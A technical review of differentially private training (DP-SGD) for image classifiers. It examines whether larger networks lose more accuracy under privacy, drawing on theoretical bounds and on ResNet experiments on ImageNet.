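# Model Size and the Accuracy Cost of Differential Privacy in Vision Models

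## Differentially private training and how its accuracy cost is measured

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record in the input of a randomised computation changes the probability of any output only slightly. In machine learning, the computation is model training, the records are the training examples and the output is the trained weights. For an image classifier, the guarantee limits what anyone can learn about a single training photograph from the trained network, however much they know about the rest of the data.

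People want such a guarantee because attacks can extract information about a model's training data. In a membership inference attack, someone with access to a model works out whether a given example was in its training set. In a reconstruction attack, they recover the example itself, as researchers have done with images from a CIFAR-10 classifier. Private training protects against both but usually reduces accuracy. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) recount in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* that several researchers had come to think the reduction was especially large for large networks. That would be a problem because large networks are the most accurate when trained without privacy.

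### The guarantee

Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one image and its label. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

One image can multiply the probability of a result by at most e^ε. δ is a small allowance for results that break this limit, and by convention it is kept below 1/N, where N is the number of training examples. Together, ε and δ form the privacy budget, and smaller values mean more privacy.

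A survey method from 1965 illustrates what a small ε means. Each person is asked an embarrassing yes-or-no question and secretly tosses a coin. After heads, they answer truthfully; after tails, they toss again and give whichever answer the second toss dictates. Three in four answers are then true, and *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) points out that ε is log 3, or about 1.1. In a similar survey with ε = 8, only about one answer in 3,000 would be false.

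In *How to DP-fy ML*, Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) classify ε ≤ 1 as strong protection and ε ≤ 10 as reasonable. They consider the formal guarantee insufficient on its own when ε is above 10. De and colleagues call ε = 8 a standard setting for machine learning, though e^ε is then about 3,000, which seems like a loose limit.

At large ε, differential privacy guarantees little protection against an attacker trying to tell whether an image was in the training set. If the attacker starts with even odds, *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) gives their highest possible success rate as 1 − (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε), which is about 52.5% at ε = 0.1 and 73.1% at ε = 1. A similar calculation in *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) gives a maximum of 99.33% at ε = 5 and 99.995% at ε = 10.

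These ceilings are worst cases over every procedure that meets the definition, and the usual training algorithm protects members better than they suggest. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) analysed the settings of a real image-classification run. It found that an attacker who wrongly flags 10% of non-members could identify at most 61% of members. The run's ε and δ alone would guarantee only a limit of 99.95%. A privacy budget near 8 can therefore provide real protection, though 61% is still high for people who need to keep their presence in a dataset secret.

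In most vision experiments, the stated ε applies to a single image, so a person who contributed twenty photographs gets a weaker guarantee.

### The networks and the datasets

An image network is a stack of layers. It can be made larger by increasing its depth, which is the number of layers, or its width, which is the number of channels (parallel feature maps) in each layer. The parameter count p is the total number of trained weights. Doubling the depth roughly doubles p, while doubling the width roughly quadruples it, because each channel in one layer feeds every channel in the next.

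Four families of networks account for most of the evidence:

- ResNets (residual networks) have shortcuts that carry a signal past each block of layers, which makes deep stacks trainable. The number in ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 is the depth.
- Wide-ResNets (WRNs) are ResNets with extra channels. WRN-16-4 has 16 layers and four times the basic width.
- NFNets, and the related NF-ResNets, are residual networks designed to train without batch normalisation, a component that private training rules out.
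- Vision Transformers (ViTs) cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words.

MNIST consists of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images in ten classes, each 32 pixels square, with 50,000 of them for training. ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes and is much harder to classify than the other two.

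### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step takes a random batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in weight space that most increases the error) and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) adapted a private version of SGD, called DP-SGD, to deep networks. One step of DP-SGD works as follows.

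1. Draw a batch by including each training image independently with probability B/N, so that the batch holds B images on average.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each image. Each gradient is a list of p numbers, one per weight.
3. Clip each gradient to the clipping norm C. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and keeps its direction, and one of length 0.6 passes unchanged.
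4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every one of the p coordinates. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by B, and move the weights against the result by an amount that the learning rate η sets.

In symbols, with w for the weights, gᵢ for the gradient of image i and ξ for a list of p independent standard normal numbers:

w ← w − η · (1/B) · [ Σ clip(gᵢ) + σC·ξ ]

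After clipping, one image can shift the sum by at most C, and the noise is meant to mask a shift of that size. Each image's gradient has to be clipped before averaging, because clipping the batch average would limit its length without limiting any one image's share of it. The value of σ does not change with the network. Kurakin, Song and colleagues (2022) note in *Toward Training at ImageNet Scale with Differential Privacy* that DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise to every parameter whatever the model's size. The length of the whole noise vector therefore grows with p.

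This argument holds only if each gradient depends on a single image, and batch normalisation breaks that condition. A batch normalisation layer rescales an image's internal signals by the mean and variance of the whole batch. Removing one image therefore changes the gradients of all the others, so clipping no longer limits each image's influence. Nearly all vision networks used the layer until a few years before this work. Kurakin and colleagues replaced it in their ResNets with group normalisation, which computes its statistics within a single image, and De and colleagues did the same in their Wide-ResNets. Ponomareva and colleagues describe two ways to keep the layer: computing its statistics from public data or adding noise to them. ViTs normally use layer normalisation, which works within one example and needs no change.

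A "private ResNet-50" is thus rarely the same network as the ResNet-50 in a standard accuracy table, and part of any accuracy difference between them can come from the swapped layers rather than the noise.

### The accountant

Every step leaks a little. A privacy accountant is a numerical routine that adds up the leakage and returns ε for a chosen δ. It needs three inputs: the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q = B/N and the number of steps T. More noise lowers ε; a higher sampling rate or more steps raise it. Sampling helps because an image outside the batch contributes nothing to that step. Abadi and colleagues proved that, within a certain range, it is enough to choose

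σ ≥ c · q · √(T · log(1/δ)) / ε,

where c is a constant. Four times as many steps at the same budget therefore call for about twice the noise.

Their worked example has q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and T = 10,000, which amounts to a hundred passes through the data. The accountant they introduced gives ε ≈ 1.26, while the best earlier theorem gives 9.34 for the same run because its bound is looser.

ε does not depend on p or C, so a network with ten times the weights, trained with the same σ, q and T, has exactly the same ε. If size makes private training harder, it does so by making the noisy gradients less useful.

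In much of the literature, the privacy analysis assumes that each image enters a batch independently, but the implementation shuffles the data and cuts it into fixed batches. Ponomareva and colleagues trace this mismatch back to the 2016 experiments and call the resulting ε values technically incorrect. When they wrote, researchers did not yet know whether shuffling gives similar protection.

### Where the accuracy goes

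Clipping, noise and the limit on steps each cost accuracy, and by different routes.

Clipping reduces the influence of images with long gradients, which biases the average away from the true gradient. Drawing more images does not correct this bias. An experimenter can measure the accuracy lost to clipping alone by clipping gradients with σ set to zero. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend using such runs to choose C, taking the smallest value that reduces accuracy only slightly.

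Noise adds variance to each update without biasing it, with a standard deviation of σC/B in each coordinate. Lowering C reduces this variance but increases the bias from clipping. In practice, a wide range of small C values works about equally well once the learning rate is adjusted to match, so De and colleagues infer that variance is probably a bigger problem than bias.

DP-SGD also limits the number of training steps. Each step uses some of the privacy budget, so training may have to stop while the error is still falling. Raising σ allows more steps but makes each one noisier. For a WRN-16-4 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 with batches of 4,096, De and colleagues found the best compromise near σ = 3 and 2,500 steps, with lower accuracy on either side. The limit puts a network that learns slowly at a disadvantage, even if it would be more accurate after longer training.

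### Three measures of the cost

Whether larger models lose more accuracy to privacy depends on which of at least three quantities is compared. Private accuracy is the test accuracy of a model trained under a stated privacy budget (ε, δ). The accuracy cost, or gap, is the accuracy of the same architecture on the same task without privacy, minus its private accuracy. The best size is the model size with the highest private accuracy when the budget and data are fixed.

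The numbers in this table are invented.

| Model | Without privacy | Private, loose budget | Gap | Private, tight budget | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 62% | 18 points |
| Large | 90% | 75% | 15 points | 58% | 32 points |

Under the loose budget, the large model has higher private accuracy but also a wider gap between its non-private and private accuracy. This result therefore supports both the claim that larger models do better under privacy and the claim that they lose more to it. Under the tight budget, the small model has both higher private accuracy and a narrower gap, so the best model size changes with the budget even though the architectures stay the same.

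Private accuracy is the relevant measure for choosing a network to deploy under a fixed privacy budget. The gap between private and non-private accuracy measures how much accuracy is lost to privacy, and a small gap does not mean that a model is good. On CIFAR-10, a model that Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh built on handcrafted image features reached 69.3% at ε = 3 and only about 71% without privacy, a gap of around two points. De and colleagues trained a WRN-16-4 to 69.2% at the same ε, but this type of network exceeds 94% without privacy. Its gap is therefore more than ten times as large, although the two models have nearly the same private accuracy.

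The gap also depends on the baseline. De and colleagues reached 86.7% on ImageNet at ε = 8 with a pre-trained NFNet-F3. They reported that this was 4.3 points below the best non-private result at the time, which came from a different model, and 1.8 points below the same NFNet-F3 fine-tuned without privacy. Only the 1.8-point difference is a gap in the sense used here. Cyffers compares roughly 90% on ImageNet without privacy with 39.2% for fully private training at ε = 8, but these are the best results of each kind, so the difference also reflects architecture and data. For a single architecture trained from scratch, Ponomareva and colleagues cite NF-ResNet-50, which reaches 76.8% without privacy and 32.4% at ε = 8.

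### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison of accuracy costs starts with matching privacy budgets, and matching ε alone is not enough. Gomez and colleagues show that a procedure with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Since δ is usually set according to dataset size, this affects almost any comparison across datasets. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) adds that there is no absolute rule for what counts as a negligible δ, which makes it possible to choose one that makes the result look better. The privacy accountant and the protected unit should also match.

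Both models must be trained on the same data. With more images, a batch of a given size is a smaller fraction of the dataset, so the same ε allows less noise or more steps. The accuracy lost to privacy therefore depends on the amount of training data as well as the architecture.

Tuning is the easiest place for a comparison of model sizes to go wrong unnoticed. The best learning rate under DP-SGD differs from the usual one and may differ between models. Kurakin and colleagues tried six learning rates for ResNet-18 and seven for ResNet-50 at every noise level, so they tuned the two models almost equally. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest a common shortcut to save computation, which is to tune a small model and reuse its settings on a large one. This is reasonable in practice, but it favours the small model in a study of size. Tuning on the sensitive data also leaks information, and De and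 colleagues say their ε values leave this out. When ε omits this leakage, extra trials for one model would give it a hidden advantage in privacy as well as accuracy.

Equal compute is harder to define. The same number of passes through the data takes more compute for a larger network, and DP-SGD adds to this. De and colleagues found that one DP-SGD update of an NF-ResNet-50 took about nine times as much compute as an ordinary SGD update. A private comparison with a short schedule, such as 10 passes, can also understate the benefit of size. In non-private runs by Kurakin and colleagues at a fixed learning rate, ResNet-50 led ResNet-18 by 2.9 points after 10 passes and by 4.5 after 90.

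Pre-training on public images changes the problem so much that results with and without it should not be compared directly. If both models in a comparison are pre-trained, they should be pre-trained on the same public images, and those images should not include the private dataset. Cyffers objects that the public and private data overlap in many experiments, as when researchers pre-train on ImageNet and then treat CIFAR-10 as sensitive. De and colleagues removed near-copies of ImageNet images from their pre-training data, and had to repeat experiments after finding that an earlier version had been checked only against ImageNet's validation images.

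## Theory: must the error grow with the number of parameters?

DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise to every weight, while clipping caps the length of the useful part of the update. The total noise therefore grows with the parameter count p, and the best-known theorems on private learning long seemed to show that it must overwhelm the useful part in a large enough network. Later theorems replace p with the number of directions in weight space that affect the loss, which can be far smaller.

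### How the noise and the gradient scale

The noise in one averaged update is (σC/B)·ξ, where each of the p entries of ξ has an expected square of 1, so

E‖noise‖² = pσ²C²/B²,

and the typical length of the noise is σC√p/B. The average of the clipped gradients is never longer than C, because none of the gradients in it is. The noise is therefore at least σ√p/B times as long as the gradient. C cancels, so a different clipping norm does not help.

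With σ = 3 and B = 4,096, close to the settings that De and colleagues found best for a WRN-16-4 at ε = 8, the noise has length 0.73C when p = 1 million and 7.3C when p = 100 million. The average gradient reaches its maximum length, C, only if every image's clipped gradient has length C and points in the same direction. If the gradients point in partly different directions and their average has length 0.1C, the noise is about 7 times as long as the average gradient in the smaller network and 73 times as long in the larger one.

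A bigger batch looks like the obvious remedy, but it raises the sampling rate, which costs privacy. Putting the accountant's rule from Abadi and colleagues, σ ≥ c·(B/N)·√(T·log(1/δ))/ε, into the ratio gives

σ√p/B ≥ c·√(p·T·log(1/δ)) / (Nε).

The batch size has dropped out. Within the range where the rule holds, only more data, fewer steps or a looser budget can offset a larger p. (There is also a floor under σ itself, which Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, derive from the number of updates alone, so it is the same for small and large networks.)

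In *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) name this imbalance and a set of theorems about convex problems as the two reasons why people came to expect large models to do worse under privacy.

### Why the length of the noise does not settle accuracy

Noise hurts only as far as it changes the loss. Suppose that near the current weights the loss is a quadratic bowl, with curvature λⱼ along direction j. Adding independent noise with standard deviation s along every direction raises the expected loss by exactly

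½ · s² · (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₚ).

The slope of the loss surface contributes nothing on average, since the noise is as likely to point uphill as downhill. The average increase in loss depends on the sum of the curvatures, so the number of parameters, p, matters only if the extra weights add to that sum.

Suppose the loss curves in 1,000 directions and is flat in all the others. In the network with 100 million weights, the noise has a total length of 7.3C, but its length within those 1,000 directions is σC√1000/B, or about 0.023C. A gradient of length 0.1C in the same directions is about four times as long as that noise. The rest of the noise moves the weights a long way without changing the loss. The effective dimension is the number of directions in which gradients vary appreciably, and here it is 1,000 whatever the size of the network.

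This calculation shows that the harm need not grow with p, but its assumptions could fail for real networks in two ways. Extra weights may add steep directions as well as flat ones. The curvature of a deep network's loss can also change as the weights move, so a direction that was flat at the start may not stay flat as thousands of noisy steps carry the weights far along the flat directions.

### The worst-case bound for convex problems

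A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. Such a loss has no poor local minimum where training can get stuck. Linear and logistic regression have convex losses, but networks with several trained layers do not, because the weights of one layer multiply those of the next.

Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, found the best error that private training can guarantee for convex problems. They assume that no example's gradient is longer than a constant L, and that the weights must stay inside a set of diameter D. They measure the excess empirical risk, which is the training loss of the private weights minus the lowest training loss that any weights in the set achieve. Averaged over n examples, the best guarantee is of order

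L·D·√p / (nε),

up to logarithmic factors. (They add up the loss over the examples instead of averaging it and set L = D = 1, so the same result appears in their paper as √p/ε.) A noisy version of SGD that takes n² steps reaches this error on every dataset. They also prove that every private algorithm has an error at least this large on some dataset.

The √p comes from the squared length of the noise. Song, Steinke and colleagues (2020), in *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent*, use a standard argument for gradient descent that makes this visible. After T steps of size η on the full dataset, with noise of variance s² in each coordinate and a starting point at distance D from the best weights, the expected excess loss is at most

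D²/(2ηT) + (η/2)·(L² + p·s²).

Longer steps shrink the left-hand term and enlarge the right-hand one. The best step size gives D·√((L² + p·s²)/T). Privacy over T steps requires s² = 2L²T·log(1/δ)/(nε)², so T cancels from the noise term. When T is large, the total is of order LD√(p·log(1/δ))/(nε).

With n = 50,000 (the size of CIFAR-10's training set), ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and constants set to 1, this comes to 0.068LD for a million parameters and 0.68LD for 100 million. No weights in the set can have an excess loss above LD, so the guarantee is uninformative once the model has a little over 200 million parameters.

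The lower bound concerns the worst case for convex problems, so it may not apply to training an image network. The hard datasets used to prove it are simple but unlike photographs. Fitting them amounts to estimating p separate averages, one for each of p yes-or-no attributes, and an accurate answer for one attribute doesn't help estimate the others. In photographs, by contrast, neighbouring pixels are largely redundant, as are many of the weights in a large network.

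The bound assumes convexity, so it does not apply to any network trained end to end. It covers logistic regression on pixels, or on features from a frozen network, if training keeps the weights within a fixed set. DP-SGD, as people use it on networks, does not restrict the weights this way.

Even where the theorem applies, it bounds only how far a privately trained model falls short of the best weights for that same model, so it doesn't show which model size has the highest private accuracy.

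### Paying for directions instead of weights

Song and colleagues removed p from the bound for generalised linear models. In these models, which include linear and logistic regression, the loss depends on the weights θ only through the inner product θ·x with an example's feature vector x. Each example's gradient is therefore a number times x, so all the gradients lie in the span of the training examples' feature vectors. The dimension of this span is the rank r of the feature matrix, which cannot exceed n or p.

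Noise outside that space does not change θ·x for any training example, so it cannot affect the training loss. Song and colleagues repeat the argument above but measure distances only inside the space. The noise term p·s² becomes r·s², and the excess loss is at most

L·‖θ*‖·√(1 + 2r·log(1/δ)) / (nε),

where ‖θ*‖ is the length of the best weights within the space. The result needs a convex loss, gradients no longer than L, a start at zero, and n²ε² steps with a suitable learning rate.

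The upper bound from Song and colleagues also requires the weights to be unconstrained, which is the main reason it differs from the 2014 bound. When the weights must stay in a bounded set, a dependence on p is unavoidable even for generalised linear models. The examples that prove this fail without the boundary, because a linear loss then has no minimum. For the unconstrained problem, Song and colleagues prove a separate lower bound that matches their upper bound up to a logarithmic factor in δ. It shows that on some datasets the error of any private algorithm must grow with the rank, which is the number of directions in use, rather than with the number of weights.

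A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a linear classifier that separates two of the classes has a rank of at most 3,072. Adding a million inputs, each a weighted sum of the pixels, would raise p above a million without changing the rank. Non-linear features can raise the rank, but never above the number of training images.

Two extensions bring the result closer to practice. If the loss is smooth but not convex and still depends only on θ·x, private gradient descent reaches a point where the gradient's length is of order √r/(nε), though that point may not be a good minimum. In the convex case, the error still depends on rank when gradients are clipped, but the algorithm minimises an altered loss. If the clipping norm is too small, the solution can be worse by a constant amount on the original loss.

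In a network, these results apply to a two-class final layer trained on frozen features. They do not apply to the earlier layers, whose gradients depend on the current weights of the other layers and so do not stay in one fixed space.

Exact rank is a brittle measure, because a gradient with a tiny component in every direction has full rank. Li and colleagues replace it with a measure of how fast the components shrink. For each k, choose the k directions that capture the gradients best, and let G_k be the greatest length of the part left over, at any setting of the weights. G₀ is then the ordinary bound on the gradient, and the sequence falls to zero at k = p. They call a loss with such a sequence restricted Lipschitz continuous. If the loss is convex and

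G_k ≤ G₀·k^(−c) for some c > ½,

then DP-SGD without a constraint on the weights has an expected excess training loss of order

G₀·D·(√log(1/δ) / (nε))^(2c/(1+2c)),

with no p in it. Here D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. A faster decay brings the exponent closer to 1.

The proof balances two errors. Treating k directions as important adds an error of about √(k·log(1/δ))/(nε) from the noise in them, and ignoring the rest adds about k^(−c). With c = 1, n = 50,000, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best k is about 600. This is the effective dimension of the problem at this privacy budget, whether the model has a million parameters or a hundred million. It depends on more than the model, since more data or a looser budget makes it worthwhile to learn more directions.

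The table compares the bounds for those values of n, ε and δ. All constants are set to 1, so the figures show only how the bounds scale. The unit is the longest possible gradient times the relevant distance in weight space.

| Bound | What it needs beyond convexity | p = 1 million | p = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bassily and colleagues | Weights in a bounded set | 0.068 | 0.68 |
| Song and colleagues, rank 3,072 | Generalised linear model, no constraint | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |
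| Li and colleagues, c = 1 | Leftover gradient falls as 1/k, no constraint | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |

Li and colleagues tested the idea on a synthetic problem, privately estimating a kind of multi-dimensional median. The error grew with the dimension when every direction mattered equally, but stayed almost constant when each successive direction mattered less, even though the gradients still spanned the whole space. By their formula, G_k in those almost-constant cases falls only as k^(−1/4) or k^(−1/2), slower than the theorem requires. The theorem's condition may therefore be stricter than necessary, at least for data like theirs, which do not vary in the added dimensions.

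Their evidence from real networks comes from language models, where most of the gradient lay in a few principal directions during fine-tuning. This makes the theory a plausible explanation for why private fine-tuning works, which is all they claim. The theorem requires a convex loss, which networks don't have, and it requires the decay to hold at every setting of the weights, while they looked at gradients only along the path of training. The theory also doesn't establish whether gradients are concentrated enough in an image network that starts from random weights.

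The length of training also makes these bounds hard to apply in practice. Li and colleagues' error bound does not depend on p, but reaching it takes on the order of n² + p·log²p steps. For n = 50,000, the n² term alone is 2.5 billion steps. De and colleagues' best run on CIFAR-10 took about 2,500 steps, though each used thousands of images where the theorem uses one. The bounds therefore do not account for the accuracy lost when the number of steps is limited.

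### A wide model with enough data

The flat rows of the table also depend on the unit staying the same as the model grows, but it often changes because wider models can have longer gradients. *Privacy for free in the overparameterized regime* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) shows that this makes the earlier bounds uninformative for a standard model of a wide network. With ε held constant, they allow an error as large as that of a model that always outputs zero. The paper then proves an informative bound for this model.

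The model, called random features, takes an input x with d values, multiplies it by a random matrix V with p rows, applies a non-linear function φ to each result, and outputs the weighted sum φ(Vx)·θ. It is a two-layer network in which only the p second-layer weights, θ, are trained. The first layer keeps its random starting values, so p can grow without any change to the data. The loss is the squared error, and the algorithm is DP gradient descent on the full dataset, with clipping.

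Their measure of cost is the excess population risk R, the expected loss on new data of the private model minus that of the same model after ordinary gradient descent. It is a gap in the sense used for accuracy, but in squared error. The theorem gives, with high probability,

|R| = Õ( d/(nε) + √(d/n) + √(n/d^1.5) ),

where Õ hides logarithmic factors. It holds under these conditions:

- The number of examples n is much larger than d and much smaller than d^1.5.
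- The parameter count p is at least of order n², with no upper limit that matters in practice.
- The privacy parameter ε is much larger than d/n.
- The inputs have a fixed length and no extreme tails, they vary appreciably in every direction, and the labels are bounded.
- The function φ belongs to a family that includes tanh and all other odd non-linear functions that do not change too steeply, but not the common ReLU function max(0, z).

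"Privacy for free" means that |R| tends to zero as n, d and p grow together within these limits. This holds when ε is constant, and also when ε shrinks towards zero more slowly than d/n. On a dataset of fixed size, privacy can still increase the error.

The theorem depends on having more data than ordinary training needs. In this range, the error of ordinary gradient descent has reached a plateau. About d examples are enough to learn what the model can learn, and more make no difference until n is far larger. The extra examples can then be used to hide each individual's contribution. Bombari and Mondelli expect the same at later plateaus, between any two successive powers of d. They do not know whether private training keeps up between plateaus, where ordinary training improves quickly.

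A rough calculation shows why the parameter count p cancels. Each example's gradient has p entries of ordinary size, so its length is about √p. The clipping threshold C therefore has to grow as √p, and the noise grows with it. But longer gradients also speed up learning, so the total training time (the number of steps times the learning rate) shrinks to about d/p. Ignoring logarithms, the noise that builds up in each weight has variance C²·(d/p)²/(nε)² = d²/(p·n²ε²). A prediction adds up p such contributions, so its noise variance is d²/(n²ε²), which does not depend on p.

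The same formulas show that the length of the noise is a poor guide to the quality of the predictions. The accumulated noise has a total length of about d/(nε), while the non-private solution has a length of about √(n/p). For CIFAR-10, where n = 50,000 and d ≈ 3,000, setting ε = 1 and p = n² makes the noise roughly thirteen times as long as the non-private solution. In the limit that the theorem describes, the private model's predictions are still almost as good as the non-private model's.

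Bombari and Mondelli mention CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as datasets that fit the required range of n. At CIFAR-10's size, however, the theorem gives no useful numerical guarantee. For ε = 1, its three terms are about 0.06, 0.24 and 0.55 without logarithms, but the logarithmic factors in the full statement push the first term alone into the thousands. Raw photographs also fit the assumptions badly, because neighbouring pixels are so alike that the data hardly vary in many directions. The result shows how the error due to privacy scales in an idealised model, but it does not cover a network trained end to end on images, because the layer that would learn visual features stays fixed in that model.

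Their experiments suggest that the conclusion holds more widely than the proof. On synthetic data with d = 100, n = 2,000 and ε = 4, the test loss of ordinary gradient descent spiked where p equals n, a familiar effect in models just large enough to fit their training data exactly. The private model's loss instead fell steadily as p grew and levelled off close to the non-private loss. This experiment lies outside the range of the theorem because n is twice d^1.5. The task was easy, though, with labels that depend on the sign of a single weighted sum of the inputs.

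The MNIST experiment comes closer to real training. Bombari and Mondelli trained two-layer, fully connected ReLU networks on 50,000 images and tuned the private training settings for each width. The networks had roughly 10⁴ to 10⁷ parameters, according to a longer version of the paper (Bombari and Mondelli, 2024). Private accuracy rose until p reached about 10⁵, then stayed level up to the largest network. In a second test, they fixed the width at 1,000 and varied the amount of data. The accuracy of ordinary training levelled off first, and private accuracy approached it as n increased.

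This is direct evidence against the simple noise argument, under which a thousandfold increase in p should make the noise vector about 30 times as long relative to the gradient. It does not test the theorem, because n is more than twice d^1.5, p is far below n², and the loss and activation function differ from the theorem's. It also does not show that private training benefits from very large models, since accuracy was flat over the last two orders of magnitude of p. MNIST is so easy that a network with 10⁵ parameters may already be large enough.

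In Bombari and Mondelli's experiments on synthetic data, the best number of training steps fell as p grew. Curves for different widths lined up when plotted against training time multiplied by p/d, as the theory predicts. On MNIST, the best number of steps also fell as width grew. Reusing a narrow network's schedule on a wide one would therefore make the comparison unfair, because it would train the wide network for too long and add avoidable noise.

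### Two-layer convolutional networks

Theorems about networks that learn their own features are rarer. Two papers from 2025 analyse a small convolutional network whose first layer is trained, so the loss is not convex. They use almost the same set-up but reach opposite conclusions about whether the noise added for privacy can help.

In both, an "image" consists of two patches. One holds a fixed signal vector whose sign gives the label, and the other holds random noise unrelated to the label. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the length of the signal divided by the typical length of the noise patch. The network has m filters for each of two classes, and its second layer is fixed. The network can reach a low training loss by learning the signal or by memorising the noise patches of its training images, but only learning the signal helps it classify new images.

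Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD*, identify a range of signal-to-noise ratios in which private training has a lower test error than ordinary training. Their activation function is nearly flat for small inputs and linear above a threshold, so a filter that responds only weakly to the signal receives almost no gradient from it. Under ordinary gradient descent, the filters cross the threshold by memorising noise patches, and the test error stays above 11% even though the training loss falls to nearly zero. Under DP gradient descent, the injected noise pushes some filters over the threshold for the signal, which they then learn quickly. If training stops early enough, the test error is at most 1%.

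In their simulations, with 1,000 training examples and 100 filters per class, private and ordinary training both gave almost perfect accuracy when the noise patches were weak. At the highest noise level, private training reached 95% and ordinary training 75%.

The theorem shows that private training can be more accurate than plain gradient descent, which is a weak baseline. It gives no reason to think that adding random noise to ordinary training, without accounting for privacy, would work less well. It therefore does not show that privacy improves on the best available training.

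Shi and colleagues' theorem also gives no reason to prefer larger models. The ε in its guarantee grows with the cube of the number of filters, and the input dimension must grow at least as fast as m⁴n². These are sufficient conditions, so wider networks may do better than the theorem guarantees.

Ding, Lei and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* that private training needs a stronger signal than ordinary training. Their activation function is max(0, z)^q with q > 2, which is curved for all z > 0. Ordinary training learns the signal if SNR^q·n is large enough. Private training also needs SNR·nε to be large enough. They also prove that private training memorises the noise patches if ordinary training does, except at extremely small ε.

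Simulations with q = 3 were consistent with this. At an SNR of 0.6, private training behaved much like ordinary training for ε = 5 and ε = 1. At ε = 0.2, memorised noise was no longer clearly below the learned signal, but raising the SNR to 3 restored normal learning.

The extra condition for private training is weak. With n = 50,000 and q = 3, and ignoring logarithmic factors, ordinary training needs an SNR of about 0.027. The private condition at ε = 1 requires only 0.00002, so it adds no further restriction. It becomes the stricter of the two only when ε is below about 0.0007, which is far smaller than any value used for images. The simulations are better evidence than the formula that privacy raises the required signal at realistic budgets.

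The two papers disagree mainly because they allow different amounts of accumulated noise. Ding and colleagues limit the number of steps so that the noise added for privacy never grows larger than the small random weights from which training starts. Shi and colleagues let it grow until it pushes filters over the threshold, which is an advantage with their activation function. A network's activation function, starting weights and training schedule determine which analysis describes it better, and neither paper shows which one fits the ResNets and ViTs in common use.

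Unlike any convex result, both theorems cover training the convolutional layer, but it is the only layer trained, and the data are artificial patches instead of photographs. Both theorems also leave out clipping. Ding and colleagues derive their privacy guarantee from the assumed data distribution, so it holds with high probability over datasets drawn from that distribution, not for every pair of neighboring datasets, as differential privacy requires. Although m appears in the conditions of both theorems, neither paper compares the accuracy of narrow and wide networks at the same privacy budget.

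## Early comparisons from scratch in which larger networks did worse

The belief that privacy hurts large vision models more than small ones comes mainly from a few experiments published between 2020 and 2022. Researchers trained image networks of different sizes privately from random weights, and the smaller ones were usually more accurate. The belief also led researchers to use small networks. Several groups used a CIFAR-10 network with only about 551,000 weights, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues had found by searching for architectures suited to DP-SGD.

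### ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues ran the comparison on the hardest dataset, ImageNet. They trained a ResNet-18 (about 12 million weights) and a ResNet-50 (about 26 million) for 10 passes through the data, with batches of 1,024 images, a clipping norm of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. At each of eight noise levels, they swept the learning rate separately for each network and kept the best accuracy. Without privacy, and also with 10 passes and a tuned learning rate, ResNet-18 reached 58.7% and ResNet-50 reached 62.1%. Each gap is the network's non-private accuracy minus its private accuracy.

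| ε | ResNet-18, private | Gap | ResNet-50, private | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 3.7% | 55.0 points | 2.4% | 59.7 points |
| 13.2 | 6.9% | 51.8 points | 5.0% | 57.1 points |
| 71 | 11.3% | 47.4 points | 7.7% | 54.4 points |
| about 10⁷ | 45.7% | 13.0 points | 44.3% | 17.8 points |
| 10⁹ | 55.4% | 3.3 points | 58.8% | 3.3 points |
| 10¹⁵ | 56.4% | 2.3 points | 58.6% | 3.5 points |

ResNet-18 had both the higher private accuracy and the smaller gap at every ε up to about 10⁷. ResNet-50 overtook it between 10⁷ and 10⁹, where the noise is negligible and the privacy guarantee is meaningless. The crossing point is approximate because the accounting software may overstate large values of ε. The gaps were equal at 10⁹, and beyond that, clipping probably causes most of the remaining gap.

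At realistic privacy budgets, the gap between accuracy with and without privacy overstates ResNet-50's disadvantage. At ε = 13.2 the two networks' gaps differ by 5.3 points, but 3.4 of those points are ResNet-50's lead without privacy. The gaps would differ by that much even if neither network had learned anything under privacy. The other 1.9 points are the difference in private accuracy, and both private models misclassify at least 93% of the test images.

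Kurakin and colleagues attributed the reversal to the noise, which moves the weights of a larger model further in total. But they called for more research into whether a smaller network is the right remedy, and noted that larger language models had done better than smaller ones in private fine-tuning.

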